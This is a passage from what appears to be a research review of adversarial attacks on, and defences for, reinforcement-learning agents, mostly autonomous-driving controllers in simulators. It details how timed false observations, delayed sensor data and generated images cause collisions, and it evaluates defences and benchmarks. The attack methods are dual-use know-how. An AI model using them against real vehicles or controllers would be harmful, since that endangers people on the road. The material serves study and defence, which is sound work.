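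Choosing the timing and the action is a reinforcement learning problem because both depend on where the traffic will be several steps later. Gradient methods work well for finding a false observation, which involves one network at one instant. The adversary that Zhang and colleagues trained had to produce a complete false observation at every step, whereas this adversary only has to learn two numbers.

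Fan and colleagues give the adversary a reward of one for a collision and zero otherwise. Using the negative of the victim's reward could have let the adversary do well by just slowing the car, because the victim's reward consists mostly of speed. Attacks without a clear aim do slow the car. When they used FGSM to try to induce a randomly chosen acceleration at every step, the PPO agent's average speed fell from 13.1 to 9.8 m/s.

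The table gives the number of collisions in 100 test episodes in medium traffic. In cells with two figures, the first is for FGSM and the second for PGD. FNI-RL is the method meant for safe driving.

| Victim | No attack | Random action, every step | Learned action, every step | Learned action and timing | Average steps attacked with learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 | 46 / 39 | 98 / 95 | 96 / 96 | 2.5 / 2.7 |
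| SAC | 0 | 47 / 39 | 94 / 79 | 88 / 98 | 2.7 / 3.4 |
| TD3 | 20 | 76 / 73 | 100 / 99 | 94 / 90 | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| FNI-RL | 2 | 49 / 38 | 100 / 97 | 94 / 89 | 2.8 / 3.0 |

With only 100 episodes, rates such as 94% and 96% are too close to rank, but the large differences are clear. Choosing the action well accounts for most of the damage. Random actions caused 38 to 76 collisions, even though the attacker used 22 to 26 steps per episode, while learned actions at every step caused 79 to 100. Timing the attacks well left the collision rate roughly unchanged but reduced the number of attacked steps per episode from 17–23 to 2–3.5.

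The SAC agent crashed less often under PGD at every step (79%) than under PGD at chosen moments (98%). In principle, an attacker that acts at every step can do anything that one acting only at chosen moments can, because at the other steps it can induce the action the car would have taken anyway. The lower figure therefore suggests that the every-step attacker had not found its best strategy, and a better attacker might cause more collisions than the table shows.

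Training for safety gave the FNI-RL agent no visible protection, as it crashed under attack about as often as the other three agents. When Fan and colleagues varied the limit on attacks against this agent from five to ten per episode, the adversary caused collisions in 86% to 94% of episodes. It never averaged more than 3.6 attacks per episode, about an eighth of the longest possible episode.

Traffic density made more difference. Collision rates with learned timing ranged from 88% to 98% in dense traffic, but from 64% to 84% in light traffic. The lower rates were probably due to the shortage of cars to hit rather than to better resistance to the false observations, because an attacker who overrode the car's actions directly did hardly any better in light traffic, at 70% to 84%.

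### What makes the left turn an easy case

Fan and colleagues state that each attack keeps the false readings within a limit ε, but they do not give its value. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the adversary shifted an oncoming car's reported position by twenty centimetres or by twenty metres. If the shift was twenty metres, any driver, human or machine, might have pulled out in front of the car. The experiment thus supports premise 3, about the harm from a few wrong actions, better than premise 2, about small changes.

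It is also unclear how much the attacker has to know. Researchers distinguish *white-box* access, where the attacker knows the victim's weights, from *black-box* access, where the victim's internals are hidden. Some black-box attackers can *query* the victim's network, feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, while others can only watch how the victim behaves. Fan and colleagues call their attack black-box because the adversary sees only observations and actions. But FGSM and PGD need a gradient from either the victim's network or a substitute, and Fan and colleagues do not explain which they used. The adversary also needs the action that the victim would take on the true observation, even at steps where the victim will act on a false one. Getting that action takes an extra run of the victim's network, so the attacker must at least be able to query it.

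The attacked agents had trained only briefly. Each trained for 12,000 steps, or about 400 attempts at the turn if every attempt ran to its full length, and the TD3 agent still crashed in a fifth of its episodes without any attack. Longer training might produce agents that keep larger safety margins, although the Atari agents of 2017 played well and were still vulnerable to attack.

Finally, the agents' input was a short list of numbers describing six nearby vehicles. A real car has to derive such a list from cameras, radar or laser scanners, whereas the attacker here altered the finished list inside the program. To falsify it from outside, an attacker would have to fool the sensors and the software that interprets them, consistently for every vehicle whose numbers were changed.

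### Sensor data that arrives late

Several newer attacks each remove some of these simplifications. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) attacks agents that drive in CARLA, a simulator with realistic street scenes. These agents receive a camera image and numbers for the car's speed and planned route, and they control steering and throttle. The PPO agent trained for 440,000 steps and the SAC agent for 235,000, far longer than the left-turn agents.

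The adversary delays data without altering it. At a chosen step, it replaces either the camera image or the numerical readings with the version from ten steps earlier. Each input is genuine, so a filter that looks for unnatural images would find nothing wrong, but the two inputs describe different moments. For example, the car may receive a current image of a queue of stopped traffic and a speed reading from before it accelerated. As in the left-turn experiment, the adversary learns when to attack, but here it also learns which input to delay. It can attack up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps.

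Xiong and Chang ran 50 episodes with each of five random seeds. Delays raised the PPO agent's collision rate from 6.8% to 35.6% and the SAC agent's from 2.8% to 18.2%. An adversary that chose when to attack but used PGD to alter the data instead of delaying it reached 16.8% against both. The third victim, DARRL, came from a method meant to withstand altered observations. Delays raised its collision rate from 2.8% to 18.6%, but PGD raised it to 32.2%, so PGD was the more harmful attack only for DARRL. Xiong and Chang had rebuilt DARRL for their simulator, which makes its results weak evidence about the original method.

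Chosen delays had the largest effect on a driving policy built on a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. They raised its collision rate to 62%, while random delays and PGD left it at 2% or lower, so testing with PGD alone would have made the policy seem robust.

These attacks were far less sparing than the one at the left turn. They used 24 to 27 steps per episode, about half of the maximum, and a ten-step delay lasts a fifth of the longest episode. Even so, most episodes with the PPO, SAC and DARRL agents ended without a collision. The better-trained agents, the different task and the different kind of attack could all have contributed, but the two experiments differ too much to separate their effects.

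Outdated information may be a large part of the problem, whether or not the two inputs match. This is a simpler explanation than Xiong and Chang's, which attributes the failures to the mismatch between the inputs. In their own comparison, the PPO agent crashed in 4% of episodes when they delayed one randomly chosen input at random moments, slightly less often than with no attack. It crashed in 12% when they delayed both inputs together, so that the inputs matched but were out of date.

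### Attacks learned from recordings of safe driving

An attacker may have no access to the victim's network, but recordings of robots and cars are often easy to find. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour are enough to plan an attack. The victims were agents trained with *safe reinforcement learning*, in which unsafe behaviour, such as speeding, incurs a separate cost that the agent learns to keep below a set limit.

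The attacker also needs a simulator of the same task, where it trains its own policy. It scores the situations this policy gets into by how much they differ from those in the safe recordings. Another network learns from the recordings to predict what the agent will observe after each action. The attacker then looks for a false observation that would lead its own policy into a high-scoring situation, and shows that observation to the victim. The method relies on the attacker's policy and the victim's policy making similar mistakes. The attacker does not have to run the victim's network before the attack.

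In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the cost is the number of steps the car spends above 10 km/h. The attack raised it from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so somebody monitoring only the return would barely have noticed the attack. The harm was modest, though. A full episode has 1,001 steps, and the cost does not include collisions. In CarRun, where a simulated car has to stay within a corridor and below a speed limit, the cost rose from 0.1 to about 257 in episodes of 300 steps.

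Across 11 pairs of separately trained agents, attacks built from recordings of one agent typically did as much damage to the other as attacks built from recordings of the victim itself. Keeping a controller's data secret may therefore offer little protection if similar controllers have been recorded.

The researchers also tested random noise of the same maximum size. Their attack did more damage than noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and limit. At a limit of 0.10 per reading, noise made a simulated drone break its rules in about 129 of 300 steps, compared with none without noise. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise hardly affected their digit classifier, but evidently this does not hold for every agent. A controller that goes as fast as the rules permit has no margin for error, so even random errors push it over the speed limit about half the time.

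Results from slower agents support this explanation. Fan, Jiang and colleagues attacked CarRun agents that another safe training method had made more cautious. These agents earned returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the faster agent. At limits up to 0.10, the attack never made them break a rule, while the faster agent had a cost of about 58 at 0.10. At a limit of 0.20, however, the slower agents had costs of 29 to 68.

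### Images that show a different scene

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, an attack that changes what the image depicts, whereas the attacks described above leave the scene the same to a human observer. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images from noise. The model learns to produce the next frame from the preceding ones, and the attacker steers it towards frames that make the victim choose a low-value action. A separate network keeps the frames realistic.

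Sun and colleagues illustrate the two versions of the attack with a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing and, in both cases, keeps going. SHIFT-O uses the true recent frames and removes the pedestrian. SHIFT-I uses the false frames already shown to build up an imaginary drive in which the car has passed the crossing.

The agents in these tests learned with deep Q-networks, and each score is an average over ten runs. In AirSim, a simulator with a camera view from the car, applying SHIFT-O at every step reduced an undefended agent's return from 40.3 to 9.8, and SHIFT-I reduced it to 6.2. The researchers also tested attacks on only a quarter of the steps, chosen by the gap between the highest and lowest estimated action values. The table gives the results for SHIFT-O.

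| Task | No attack | A quarter of steps attacked | Every step attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 1.2 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 20.8 | 9.8 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −354.0 |

Attacking a quarter of the steps was enough to make the agent lose nearly every point in Pong, but in Doom, a shooting game, the agent kept most of its score. A missed ball in Pong loses a point, whereas a Doom player can presumably often make up for a bad move. The degree to which Premise 3 holds therefore varies greatly between tasks. SHIFT-I did reduce the Doom score to −326 by attacking a quarter of the steps, but that version keeps showing imaginary frames between its attacks, so the agent never sees a true frame that would help it recover.

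SHIFT does not strictly test premise 2, because an agent that fails to brake for a pedestrian it cannot see may be responding correctly to the image it receives. This resembles the three-state world, where the adversary could make one state look exactly like another. A smoother or better-trained network would not restore the missing pedestrian to the image. The agent would need memory or a second sensor that the attacker had not reached.

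The size of the change is also hard to judge with a single ε, the limit on how much any pixel may change. In Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a road, Sun and colleagues compared altered and true frames with a standard similarity score on which identical images score 1. SHIFT-O frames scored 0.9990, while frames that PGD had altered by at most one grey level per pixel scored 0.9972. Removing one small object changes a few pixels by a lot, so it barely lowers the similarity score but requires a large ε. A guarantee for changes of one grey level would not cover it.

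Such attacks may still be detectable. Sun and colleagues argue that no existing method can change the meaning of the scene while staying consistent with earlier frames and close to the truth. If a pedestrian vanishes between two frames, an agent with memory could detect the change. The imaginary drive is consistent from frame to frame, but a single true image would expose it. The method also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's policy and defences, as well as the true state at every moment.

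### From a crash rate to a risk

The experiments are strong evidence for premise 2. Agents failed in Atari games and in several driving simulators, whether their inputs were images or lists of measurements, and after training with many algorithms. Not every agent fails under every attack, since the vision-language policy withstood PGD, but that policy failed under another attack. The evidence for premise 3 is strongest in tasks that leave little chance to recover, such as playing Pong or crossing a busy junction, and weaker in Doom or for a car that keeps well below its speed limit.

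The simulator experiments, however, assume premise 4. In each one, the program gives the attacker the true observation, lets it compute a change and passes the altered observation to the agent before the agent acts. A simulator can wait while the attacker computes, but a moving car cannot, although an attacker may be able to prepare some changes in advance. The only physical test among these studies keeps the most important assumption, that the attacker can change the observation inside the software. The attack by Fan, Jiang and colleagues made a small wheeled robot leave an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, while random noise never did so, but they altered the encoded camera data and did not try to fool the camera itself.

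An attacker who can rewrite a car's sensor data in this way may also have cruder options, such as sending false brake commands. Fan and colleagues consider direct control of the actions unrealistic because it requires higher privileges than falsifying observations. Whether it does depends on the vehicle's design, which a simulator like SUMO does not model.

Simulators can be more informative about accidental errors, provided that the errors are realistic. Xiong and Chang randomly delayed one input to a PPO agent in well over half of the maximum number of steps, and the agent did not crash more often, whereas chosen delays multiplied its collision rate by five. The drone, however, did break its rules under random noise. To find out which case is closer to their own, engineers would have to measure the faults of their sensors and reproduce them in the simulator.

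The risk that deliberate attacks add to each trip is roughly the probability of an attack multiplied by the probability that the attack causes a crash. The experiments estimate only the second probability. If attackers falsified the observations on one trip in ten million and succeeded 96% of the time, they would add about one crash per ten million trips. If attacks were a thousand times as common, they would add about one crash per ten thousand trips.

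## Defence experiments and the gap between classifiers and agents

Almost all the agents that crashed or lost in these simulators had trained without any defence against false observations. Researchers have proposed many defences, the earliest of which came from work on image classifiers. That field had the advantages of a correct label for every input, a fixed dataset, a standard set of attacks and a public ranking.

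*Adversarial training*, the main defence for classifiers, relies on knowing the correct label for each altered image. For each training image, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to find a harmful change, then trained the network to give the altered image its original label. That label stays correct because a seven with slightly altered pixels is still a seven. Testing is just as simple because every classifier is tested on the same images. RobustBench, a public ranking, scores classifiers by the share of images they still classify correctly under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that need no manual tuning, so designers can't raise their score by choosing a weak attack.

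### A return in place of a label

A driving agent learns from rewards, without being told whether it was right to brake, and a collision may be due to something it did five steps earlier. Working out which action was responsible is the *credit assignment* problem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, suggests that this problem and the lack of a fixed training set may explain why so few defences existed for agents in 2021. An agent collects its own training data, so anything that changes its policy also changes the data. For example, if an attack makes a simulated robot fall over at its third step, the data will contain many falls and very little walking.

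The return is also a less exact measure of an attack's success. An attack that changes a classifier's correct label always causes an error, but an agent's changed action may be as good as the original or better. In Freeway, one agent trained by Oikarinen and colleagues averaged 33.2 points without an attack and 33.4 when PGD altered every frame by up to three grey levels. PGD searched for any change of action, not specifically a harmful one.

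The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of agent. Zhang and colleagues tested an undefended PPO agent in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot must walk forward. Its return was 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under an attack based on its *critic*, the network that estimates values during training. For PPO, that attack searches for an observation that resembles a bad situation, which need not lead to a bad action. Their own attack, Robust Sarsa, reduced the return to 914 with the same perturbation set. It learns how much return each action brings from the trained agent's behaviour, then searches for the false observation that leads to the worst action. A test with the critic attack alone would have made the agent seem almost perfectly robust.

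### Adversarial training without labels

In an early attempt to apply the classifier defence to agents, Behzadan and Munir attacked deep Q-networks during training on Atari games. The attacked frames went into the agent's store of past experience, from which it learned as usual. According to Zhang and colleagues, this raised the Pong agent's score under attack from −21 to only −5, out of a possible 21.

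Zhang and colleagues got an even worse result when they repeated the training with attacks on half of the frames. Under a ten-step PGD attack, their agent lost every point, as did an agent with no defence. It also played worse without an attack, averaging 10.1, whereas an ordinary agent won every point.

In simulated locomotion, the same approach almost completely prevented learning. An ordinary PPO agent in Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, earned 3,168 points. An agent that trained with attacks on half of its steps earned 174 even when nobody attacked it, and one that trained with attacks on every step earned 6.

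These agents failed even though they trained under a weak attack, the critic attack, which had barely affected the finished agent in Walker2d. An attack that hardly affects a trained agent may still prevent an untrained one from learning to stand. Zhang and colleagues consider the critic attack a poor model of false observations for PPO, so we can infer little from their results about training with better attacks. Li, Lv and colleagues trained agents against a much stronger adversary, and those agents did learn the task, though they earned less than usual.

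The Atari failures may have a different cause. Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that the weakness lies mainly in how the network interprets the image. Adding attacked frames to the agent's experience does not directly limit how much the network's outputs differ between very similar images.

### Attacks that are too strong or too weak

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace the difficulty to the strength of the training attack. If the attack is too strong, the agent earns no reward whatever it does and has nothing to learn from, and if it is too weak, the agent never needs to change its policy. Someone training a classifier can use one ε for the whole dataset, but for an agent the same ε may be too weak in some situations and too strong in others.

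Their example is a narrow bridge. In open country, an attacker can hide nearly all information from the agent without doing lasting harm, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible. The agent should learn to avoid the bridge if another route exists. Otherwise, the trainer has to weaken the attack on the bridge.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues therefore limit how much return an attack may destroy, as well as the size of the perturbation. Let Q be the best achievable return after a given action in a given state, and Q_worst the best achievable return under the strongest permitted attack. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

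Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst)

If Q is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, a return of 68 must remain achievable. This rule allows large perturbations in open country but only small ones on the bridge.

The value of α also determines how much ordinary return the agent gives up for safety. Roughly, the agent switches to a safer route if the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary return. At α = 0.6 this ratio is 1.5, so a detour that lowers ordinary return by 10 points must raise worst-case return by more than 15. If the strongest attack can remove all reward on every route, every route has the same worst case and the agent never takes a detour, so designers still have to choose a sensible perturbation set.

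Nobody knows the best achievable returns in deep reinforcement learning, so the program trains networks to predict how much return a slightly older copy of the agent would earn under attacks of different strengths. At each step, it checks 40 strengths and finds the largest that preserves enough of the predicted return. It then draws a strength at random, usually below that limit, and uses an ordinary gradient attack to choose the direction of the change.

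Schott, Gherbi and colleagues tested this in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, by training an already competent agent for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well only near that strength, while those trained at random strengths did well over a wider range. The agent with α at 0.6 beat both kinds at every strength tested and kept more of its ordinary return.

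Starting from a competent agent avoids the beginner's problem that may have ruined the Hopper agents. The evidence is still narrow, with three training runs per setting. In the main comparison, the test attack used the same gradient method as the training attack, although Schott, Gherbi and colleagues report similar trends for other methods. An adversary trained against the finished agent would be a harder test.

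### The agent's own action as the label

Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing label with the action the agent chooses on the true observation. Their penalty, derived from their bound on lost value, keeps the action probabilities on false observations close to those on the true one.

In PPO with continuous actions, the network outputs the mean μ of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the agent draws its action from that curve. For a single action, the penalty in state s is

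½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]² / σ²

If the true observation leads to a mean acceleration of 0.2, the worst false one leads to 0.5, and σ is 0.3, the penalty is 0.5. An adjustable weight sets how much the penalty counts against the ordinary reward. This method is called SA-PPO.

The worst false observation is hard to find. The penalty and its gradient are both zero at the true observation, so an ordinary gradient search that starts there never moves. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to get the search moving, but it may still miss the worst case. As an alternative, they calculate an upper limit on the penalty that holds for every false observation in the set but may be higher than the true maximum.

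SA-DQN applies the idea to deep Q-networks. For every false observation in the set, a training penalty pushes the estimated value of the originally preferred action above the values of all the others by a small margin. This closely resembles robust classification, with the preferred action as the correct class. But the "label" comes from the agent, so if the agent prefers a bad action, the penalty makes it choose that action more consistently.

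The table gives returns without an attack and under ten-step PGD, the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues used on these Atari agents. The adversarially trained agents were attacked on half of their training steps. The SA agents trained using a search for the worst observation rather than the upper limit.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SA-PPO or SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
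| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 34 / 24 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 |

The penalty helped in every task, but by very different amounts. Under attack, the agent kept 92% of its return in Humanoid but only 40% in Hopper. Because training results vary considerably from run to run, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with each method in the locomotion tasks. The typical SA-PPO agent was consistently more robust than the typical PPO agent.

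### Keeping the values of actions apart

SA-DQN tries to keep the agent's preferred action from changing, even if another action is almost as good. RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, focuses on preventing changes to a much worse action. For each action, it calculates an interval containing every value the network could estimate for any observation in the perturbation set. It does this by starting from the possible range of every pixel and calculating the possible range of every unit, layer by layer.

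If the intervals for two actions' estimated values do not overlap, no permitted observation can reverse their order. RADIAL penalises overlap in proportion to the difference between the two estimates and requires a margin of half that difference. Suppose braking has an estimated value of 10, accelerating 6 and coasting 9.8, and each estimate can shift by 1.5 up or down. The interval for braking (8.5 to 11.5) then overlaps the one for coasting (8.3 to 11.3) but not the one for accelerating (4.5 to 7.5).

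- Accelerating can rise to 7.5 and braking can fall to 8.5. The required margin is 2, so the shortfall is 1. Multiplied by the difference of 4, it gives a penalty of 4.
- Coasting can rise to 11.3, and its required margin is 0.1, so the shortfall is 2.9. The difference is only 0.2, so the penalty is 0.58.

The penalty is small for confusing braking with coasting, so training concentrates on separating braking from accelerating. The total loss is a weighted average of the penalty and the ordinary training loss. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues use a different version that raises the lowest possible probability of good actions and reduces the highest possible probability of bad ones.

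The next table gives average scores over 20 games in which PGD attacked every frame. The robust agents had been trained to withstand changes of one grey level.

| Game and agent | No attack | 1 grey level | 3 grey levels | 5 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
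| RoadRunner, ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

The defences work against PGD, and RADIAL protects agents well beyond the limit used in training. But PGD may be too weak a test, because an undefended Pong agent trained with A3C, another standard algorithm, also won every point when PGD changed pixels by up to three grey levels.

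Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added a harsher score. At each step, their program uses the intervals to list every action an attacker might cause, then carries out the one the agent rates lowest. For changes of one grey level, the A3C agent's score fell from 21 to −21, while RADIAL's agents still scored 21. The intervals are often too wide, especially for networks that have not trained with them, so the list may include actions that no attack can cause. The A3C agent's true worst-case score therefore lies somewhere between −21 and 21.

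The locomotion results need similar caution. Oikarinen and colleagues tested their RADIAL agents with an attack that changes the action as much as possible, and the Hopper agent kept 3,252 of 3,737 points. In earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the SA-PPO agent in Hopper kept 2,997 points under that attack but only 1,403 under Robust Sarsa, so RADIAL agents may also be more vulnerable to Robust Sarsa.

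### Training against an adversary that learns

Steadying the network doesn't fix a policy that is itself weak, as the grid world with traps showed. Zhang and colleagues designed *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA) in 2021 to address this. ATLA alternates between training the agent and training the learned adversary from their attack experiments, so the agent can't rely on the weaknesses of one fixed attack.

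Agents with memory in the form of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, were more robust than those without it. In a few of the four locomotion tasks, ATLA did better than penalties on the network's outputs. Combining ATLA with such penalties achieved the best results at the time, which fits the view that the network and the policy have separate weaknesses.

Earlier tests had underestimated the damage an adversary could do. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, Robust Sarsa cut an ordinary agent's return to less than a tenth, and the robot nearly stopped. The learned adversary made the robot run in the wrong direction, for a large negative return. It also reduced the returns of SA-PPO agents further than previous attacks had. The SA-PPO scores under Robust Sarsa therefore overestimated worst-case performance, even though Zhang and colleagues had developed strong new attacks to test their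 defence.

The same has happened in classifier research. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a study by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues that broke 13 published classifier defences with better attacks. Most of those were *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker develops with knowledge of the defence. Attacks designed for undefended networks are not enough to test a defence seriously.

### Two defences for the left turn

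For driving, the adversary's goal matters as well as its strength. The adversary in *Less is More* earned reward only for collisions. Two defences for unprotected left turns also train the car against adversaries that aim to cause collisions.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called IGCARL. As in the earlier attack, the adversary chooses a target acceleration for the car, but it attacks at every step. The car learns to drive against this adversary under two constraints. First, its actions on true and false observations must stay close, much as in SA-PPO. Second, its action on the true observation must have a low risk of collision according to the adversary's value estimates, which keeps the car from becoming worse at driving with correct information. When the policy violates a constraint, training increases that constraint's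 weight.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARRL, a criticality-aware method. Its adversary can attack at most five of the 30 steps in an episode, so it must learn which moments are critical. On the other steps, the adversary's chosen acceleration has no effect, so training ignores it and adjusts only when the adversary attacks. Because attacks are rare, the agent stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. A penalty for changing its action applies only to the attacked steps.

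The table gives success rates, the percentage of episodes in which the car completed the turn without a collision. DARRL is the earlier robust driving method that Xiong and Chang also tested, and SAC-Lag is a safe-driving method without adversarial training.

| Limit ε | IGCARL | DARRL in IGCARL's test | CARRL | SAC-Lag in CARRL's test | DARRL in CARRL's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 98.5 | 100 | 96.3 | 81.7 |
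| 0.01 | 96.0 | 97.4 | – | – | – |
| 0.03 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 96.3 | 68.0 | 48.2 |
| 0.05 | 87.2 | 68.2 | 95.6 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| 0.07 | – | – | 61.3 | 38.7 | 34.8 |

Fan, Wei and colleagues report that IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9%. This is the relative improvement at ε = 0.05, where the rate rose by 19 percentage points. The claim holds only for the two larger values of ε, because at ε = 0.01 IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL.

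IGCARL also succeeded more often at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03. An adversary with the larger limit can do everything that one with the smaller limit can. If the same agent faced both, then the stronger adversary had not found its best attack, and the agent's true success rate at 0.05 is at most about 75%.

CARRL's headline figure, a reduction in collisions of at least 22.66%, is in percentage points. It comes from the largest limit, where SAC-Lag crashed in 61.33% of episodes and CARRL in 38.67%. At a limit of 0.05, the rates were 50.5% and 4.4%, a difference of 46 points. If a scaled distance of 1 represents the 200-metre sensing range, a limit of 0.05 would let the adversary shift another car's observed position by ten metres, a large error at a junction.

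Part of CARRL's advantage may come from slower driving. Without an attack, the CARRL and PPO cars both completed every turn, but CARRL's averaged 10.98 m/s, 15% slower than PPO's. Wei and colleagues then removed the limit of five attacks and compared CARRL with a version trained under continuous attack. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower, and its success rate was 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, the share of episodes in which the car neither crashed nor completed the turn was about 33 points higher for CARRL. Waiting at a junction is safer than crashing, but a car is still vulnerable if an attacker can make it stop.

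Both groups tested their agents with learned adversaries, which are far better tests than FGSM with a random target. But each adversary had the same design as the one used in training, and Fan, Wei and colleagues do not state whether they trained a new one against each finished agent. If they reused an adversary from training, the agent had already learned to resist it. Wei and colleagues did vary the attack by removing its budget. The IGCARL experiments also included gradient and random changes, but for these the researchers measured how much the car's action changed, not how often it crashed.

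A policy whose actions are stable at a few sampled observations can still fail over a whole episode. In the measurement above, TD3 was the method compared with IGCARL that reacted least to small changes along the gradient, yet its car completed only 5% of turns against the learned adversary at ε = 0.05.

### The cost in ordinary performance

Robust training often, but not always, reduces performance when there is no attack. SA-PPO raised the attack-free return in Humanoid by about a quarter, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robust objective can help when a task is hard to learn. But in HalfCheetah, Oikarinen and colleagues measured 4,724 points for RADIAL and 5,566 for ordinary PPO without an attack. Ordinary PPO also scored higher under attack until the attack limit reached 0.15, where it fell to 1,484 while RADIAL scored 4,009. Whether robust training is worthwhile therefore depends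 on how large the errors are likely to be.

Robust training may lower an agent's score less in new situations than in familiar ones. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of three games from ProcGen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. In CoinRun, RADIAL lowered the score on the training levels from 8.31 to 7.12, but on the full range of levels, agents trained with and without it both scored about 6.7. In Jumper, the difference shrank from 2.1 points to 0.4. Ordinary training had apparently produced skills that worked only on familiar levels.

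A more serious objection is that training agents to withstand small, deliberate changes may make them less robust to natural ones. Korkmaz argues this in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (AAAI 2023). She found that changes in brightness or contrast, blurring and slight rotation can also make Atari agents fail, and that agents with standard training withstood these changes better than adversarially trained agents. This would be a bad trade-off for a car, since the light changes every day and attacks may never happen.

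The ProcGen results partly address Korkmaz's result. On the full range of levels in FruitBot, the RADIAL agent matched the ordinary agent without an attack and scored 25.8 to the ordinary agent's 8.5 when PGD changed pixels by up to five grey levels. The two driving defences also kept their advantage under attack in lighter and denser traffic. But none of these tests contradicts Korkmaz's result, because a new level or a busier road is a different kind of change from a darker picture. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address changing environmental conditions, and they leave contrast and brightness for future work. Training against changes of up to one grey level gives no assurance about an image in which every pixel is 20 grey levels brighter, because that image is far outside the perturbation set.

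### A common benchmark for agents

The two driving papers show why agent research needs common tests. They share several authors and use the same junction, but without an attack, DARRL completed 98.5% of turns in one and 81.7% in the other. Wei and colleagues cite IGCARL but do not include it in their comparison, so the two papers' results cannot show which defence is better.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, provide a shared software library for testing attacks and defences on agents. They write that classifier research has standard tools, while studies of agents are hard to compare because they use custom programs, limits and scores. They tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, for 600 episodes each, in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and in a simple motorway simulator. The score combines returns over a range of attack limits and divides the result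 by the same agent's score with no attack or defence, so 1 means no loss.

All the defences filter observations before they reach a trained agent. For a SAC agent in LunarLander, PGD reduced the score to 0.59, and averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75. Other filters lowered the score more than the attacks did. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones reduced a DQN agent's score under FGSM from 0.79 to −2.02, probably because it misclassified ordinary changes during the landing as attacks.

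Mohan and colleagues call averaging consistently strong, but their motorway results contradict this. Without a defence, the motorway SAC agent lost nothing to any of the attacks, but averaging reduced its score to about 0.54. Averaging three observations mixes in other cars' past positions, so the filter may cause the same trouble as the delays in Xiong and Chang's attack. The motorway PPO agent scored 1.000 with every attack and every filter. It may have been choosing its actions almost regardless of what it observed, in which case its score doesn't measure robustness.

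The attacks in RoAd-RL use the policy's gradient but do not account for the filter, so they are not adaptive. An attacker who knows that the agent averages three observations can choose perturbations that shift the average. The benchmark also leaves adversarial training and certified methods for future versions, so it cannot yet compare SA-PPO, RADIAL, ATLA and the driving defences with one another.

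Agent research now has shared software and several defences that work against strong attacks, but it still lacks an equivalent of the AutoAttack test for classifiers. Such a test would take a lot of computation. AutoAttack needs only a finished classifier and a fixed set of images, whereas the learned adversaries that do the most damage to agents have to train for many episodes against each new one. Results also vary between training runs of the same method, so a fair ranking would have to train adversaries against several agents per defence.

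## Matches against superhuman Go programs

Some of the agents that failed in simulators had trained only briefly, so more training might have removed their weaknesses. Attacking the best Go programs, which have trained for years, tests this idea. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They used an *adversarial policy*, an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail. This opponent played only legal moves and did not alter KataGo's observations.

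In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo learns and searches

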